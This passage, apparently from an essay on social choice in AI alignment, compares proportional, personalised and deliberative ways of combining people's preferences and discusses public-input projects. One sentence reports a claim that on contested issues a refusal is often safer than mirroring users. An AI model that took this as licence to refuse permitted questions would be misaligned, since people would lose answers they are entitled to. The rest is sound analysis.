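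The method also limits the gains from lying. If the two people who prefer A falsely rank B below C, the policy doesn't change, because B does no worse against C than it does against A. In general, a group with a share w of the population can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting.

In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional policy gave every group's favourite at least 49 per cent of the group's share on average, while standard RLHF and Nash learning gave some favourites nothing. But people preferred its choice to a film picked at random only 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 78 per cent for the other two methods. The results for language models were less clear. When groups were defined by the style of answer they preferred, the worst-served group received 50 per cent of its due share under the proportional policy, against 38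 per cent under DPO. When groups were defined by expertise, the figures were 14 and 13 per cent. The language-model test used simulated people, with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, supplying the preferences and sorting the answers into groups.

Giving answers in proportion to their popularity can satisfy fewer people than always giving the most popular one. If 40 per cent of people prefer A and 60 per cent prefer B, a system that always answers B gives 60 per cent of people their favourite. A system that doesn't know who is asking, and randomly answers A 40 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent of the time, does so for only 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52 per cent. A proportional policy makes more sense for stories or images, where each user sees many outputs and may enjoy variety, than for a question that each person asks once.

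Proportionality by headcount also does not account for how much people need an answer. The talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* argues for some randomness in automated decisions, based on the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. On that view, the low-income students' strong claim to hear about the grant could entitle them to much more than their 20 per cent share.

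### A model fitted to each user

A developer who knows who is asking doesn't need to draw at random. In one common approach, the reward model receives a list of numbers vᵢ that summarises user i's tastes, along with the answer:

$$P(i \text{ picks } y \text{ over } z) = \sigma\big(r(y; v_i) - r(z; v_i)\big)$$

The system learns the function r from everyone's comparisons and estimates each user's vᵢ from that user's own. Because users share r, a new user may need to make only a few comparisons.

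In the running example, suppose each person picks their true favourite between A and B 90 per cent of the time. A new user who has not yet chosen anything has a 40 per cent chance of belonging to the group that prefers A. If they pick A over B, that chance rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or about 86 per cent. If they pick A again in a second independent comparison, it rises to 98 per cent.

This works only if new users resemble people the model has already learned from. Halpern and colleagues note that personalisation sometimes depends on strong assumptions about how these summaries vary, or on fine-tuning only part of the model. A user's record can also be a poor guide to the current request, as the coffee example in the previous section showed. And low-income students who have never heard of the Pell Grant can't ask for it or show that they want to hear about it, so a system that relies only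 on their past choices might leave it out.

### Decisions that affect other people

Personalisation assumes the answer is the user's own business. A landlord can reasonably choose the tone of a letter to an applicant, but a preference for rejecting applicants of a particular religion is not just a matter of taste. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that an assistant should respond to the needs of both users and society, and that the principles for weighing their claims should come from a fair process of social deliberation.

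Some decisions can't be divided between users. A hospital with one kidney and two patients has to choose one of them, even if it has trained several reward models. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) discuss systems that allocate medical resources, sentence defendants or screen job applicants. People can reasonably disagree about such decisions because their moral views can conflict even when each view is coherent and compatible with individual rights and tolerance. Schuster and Kilov argue that none of crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI gives a controversial decision of this kind enough justification or political legitimacy.

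Personalisation could also entrench people's views. Someone who only gets political answers that match their own opinions may become more confident in them and less able to understand anyone else's. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small partly to avoid echo chambers, but they don't measure the effect. A small ensemble may not prevent echo chambers, because two language models, one for each side of a dispute, are enough to tell every user what they already think. Showing each user both answers would do more to prevent them. Halpern and colleagues say that on highly contested issues, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than trying to mirror the population.

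A developer might personalise tone and detail, present several views on contested questions, and apply a single rule to decisions that affect others. But people will disagree about where those boundaries lie. For example, a rejected applicant would disagree with a landlord who regards the choice of tenant as a private matter.

### Each rule can elect itself

If people disagree about the rule, voting on it may not settle the matter, because the result can depend on how the votes are counted. Suppose the five people in the running example choose between the Borda count, which gives them A; majority rule, which gives them B; and a rule that returns the vague answer C whenever people disagree. If they care only about the answer they will get, they rank the rules exactly as they rank the answers. A Borda count then selects the Borda count, with 7 points to 6 for majority rule and 2 for the third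 rule, while a majority vote selects majority rule. Each further vote on how to hold the previous vote would have the same problem.

The regress is less severe if people don't know what each rule will give them. A rule for a chatbot settles thousands of questions, and someone in the majority on one may be in the minority on the next, so they have a reason to ask whether the rule is acceptable in general.

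In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) made this uncertainty part of the procedure. In five studies with 2,508 participants, they compared people who chose a principle for an AI system knowing their own position with people who chose before learning it. People who didn't know their position more often chose principles that prioritised the worst-off, and more often endorsed such principles on reflection. Attitudes to risk didn't explain the difference, which seemed to come from thinking more about fairness. This counts against the suggestion that people behind the veil favour the worst-off only because they are cautious, but it doesn't refute Harsanyi's view that they ought to maximise expected utility.

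Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to discover the true moral principles. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, develop this idea, arguing that developers should align AI with the principles that a fair process produces. They reject the view that AI should simply follow human intentions, or be helpful, honest and harmless, because they think these standards give too little guidance when several parties are involved and neglect the need to justify an AI system's behaviour to the people it affects.

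A sceptic can reply that a process needs rules about who takes part, how long they deliberate and what happens if they still disagree, and that people will dispute those as well. The best answer seems to be that a rule can be justified without being chosen by an earlier rule. People who lose a vote often accept the result if they had an equal say, heard the reasons and can reopen the question later. These conditions don't identify one correct procedure, but they rule out many, including a company choosing the rule privately without disclosing it.

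Conitzer and colleagues want social choice theory to inform the whole process. To decide whose preferences to collect, developers could borrow methods for selecting representative citizens' assemblies, let the people affected elect representatives, or let them delegate their say to someone they trust. Rules that select several winners could produce an answer that lists a few representative views. They predict, but don't show, that using social choice theory would make systems fairer and more accurate and increase public support. People can use the theory to see what each rule gives up, but as Arrow's theorem implies, they still have to decide which sacrifice to make.

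That leaves the choice to some group of people. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out that collective decisions arise throughout development, from whether to build a system at all to the choice of training objective, and that different groups may deserve different weights at each stage. They suggest that a deliberative council advised by experts could set those weights. The council would need its own voting rule, but its members could at least debate that rule in public.

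### Which compromises do people endorse?

Researchers can also ask people to judge the results of different rules. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked US adults to imagine that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals. Each proposal helped three equally large groups by different amounts, for example by reducing the cost of a medical visit, shortening the wait for an appointment or adding years of life. Participants picked the "best compromise".

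In one scenario, the first option saves one group $1 per visit and the other two groups $101 each, while another option saves every group $51. The first has the higher sum, 203 to 153, but the second has the higher product, 132,651 to 10,201. The task had four versions, each with 102 participants. One showed only the numbers, and the others added charts that represented the sums as areas, the products as volumes, or both.

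| Choice when the sum and the product disagree | Numbers only | With charts |
|---|---|---|
| Option with the highest product (Nash) | 54% | 67–76% |
| Option with the highest sum (utilitarian) | 17% | 11–18% |

Random guessing would give each option 33 per cent. Participants also preferred the option with the highest Nash product to the egalitarian option, and to the one favoured by a sum with a penalty for inequality, whatever the size of the penalty. The charts seem to have helped people understand the task. When the sum and the product favoured the same option, 42 per cent of participants chose it from numbers alone, compared with 64 to 76 per cent with charts.

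This is good evidence that people dislike compromises that leave one group with almost nothing, but weaker evidence against utilitarianism. A utilitarian who thinks the first 50 dollars matter more than the next 50 might also choose 51 dollars for everyone. The word "compromise" may also suggest an even split. The Nash choice depends on where zero is set, as discussed in the third section. Adding 50 to every figure would make the unequal option win on both measures.

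The two functions seldom disagree on existing data. Moore and colleagues applied both to three datasets, and based on the counts they report, the verdicts differed in roughly 0.7 to 1.5 per cent of cases. In scenarios with randomly generated numbers, they differed in 17 per cent.

### Public input in practice

Anthropic's researchers wrote the first constitution for constitutional AI themselves, "in a fairly ad-hoc way", as Conitzer and colleagues quote them. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried a more public approach called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals on Polis, an online platform that groups participants by how they vote. The researchers then trained a model on the principles with the broadest support.

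They stated their rule for measuring support, which multiplies together the estimated shares of each opinion group that agree with a principle, much like Nash welfare with groups in place of people. Suppose one group has 800 members and another has 200. If 90 per cent of the larger group and 20 per cent of the smaller one accept a principle, it has 76 per cent support overall but a product of only 0.18. If 60 per cent of each group accept another principle, it has 60 per cent support overall but a product of 0.36, so it ranks higher.

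The rule covered only part of the process. The researchers also decided which proposals to remove as duplicates or off-topic and how to reword the rest as training instructions. The rule selected principles but did not determine what the model should do when two of them conflict. If an AI judge compares some answers by one principle and some by another, a single reward model trained on those comparisons combines the principles by something like a Borda count, as it does with helpfulness and harmlessness.

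In 2023, OpenAI paid ten outside teams to test ways of collecting public input. In 2025, it asked about 1,000 people from around the world to judge answers to questions on which people's values differ, and compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI revised the document in some places where the two differed, but the company decided which changes to adopt.
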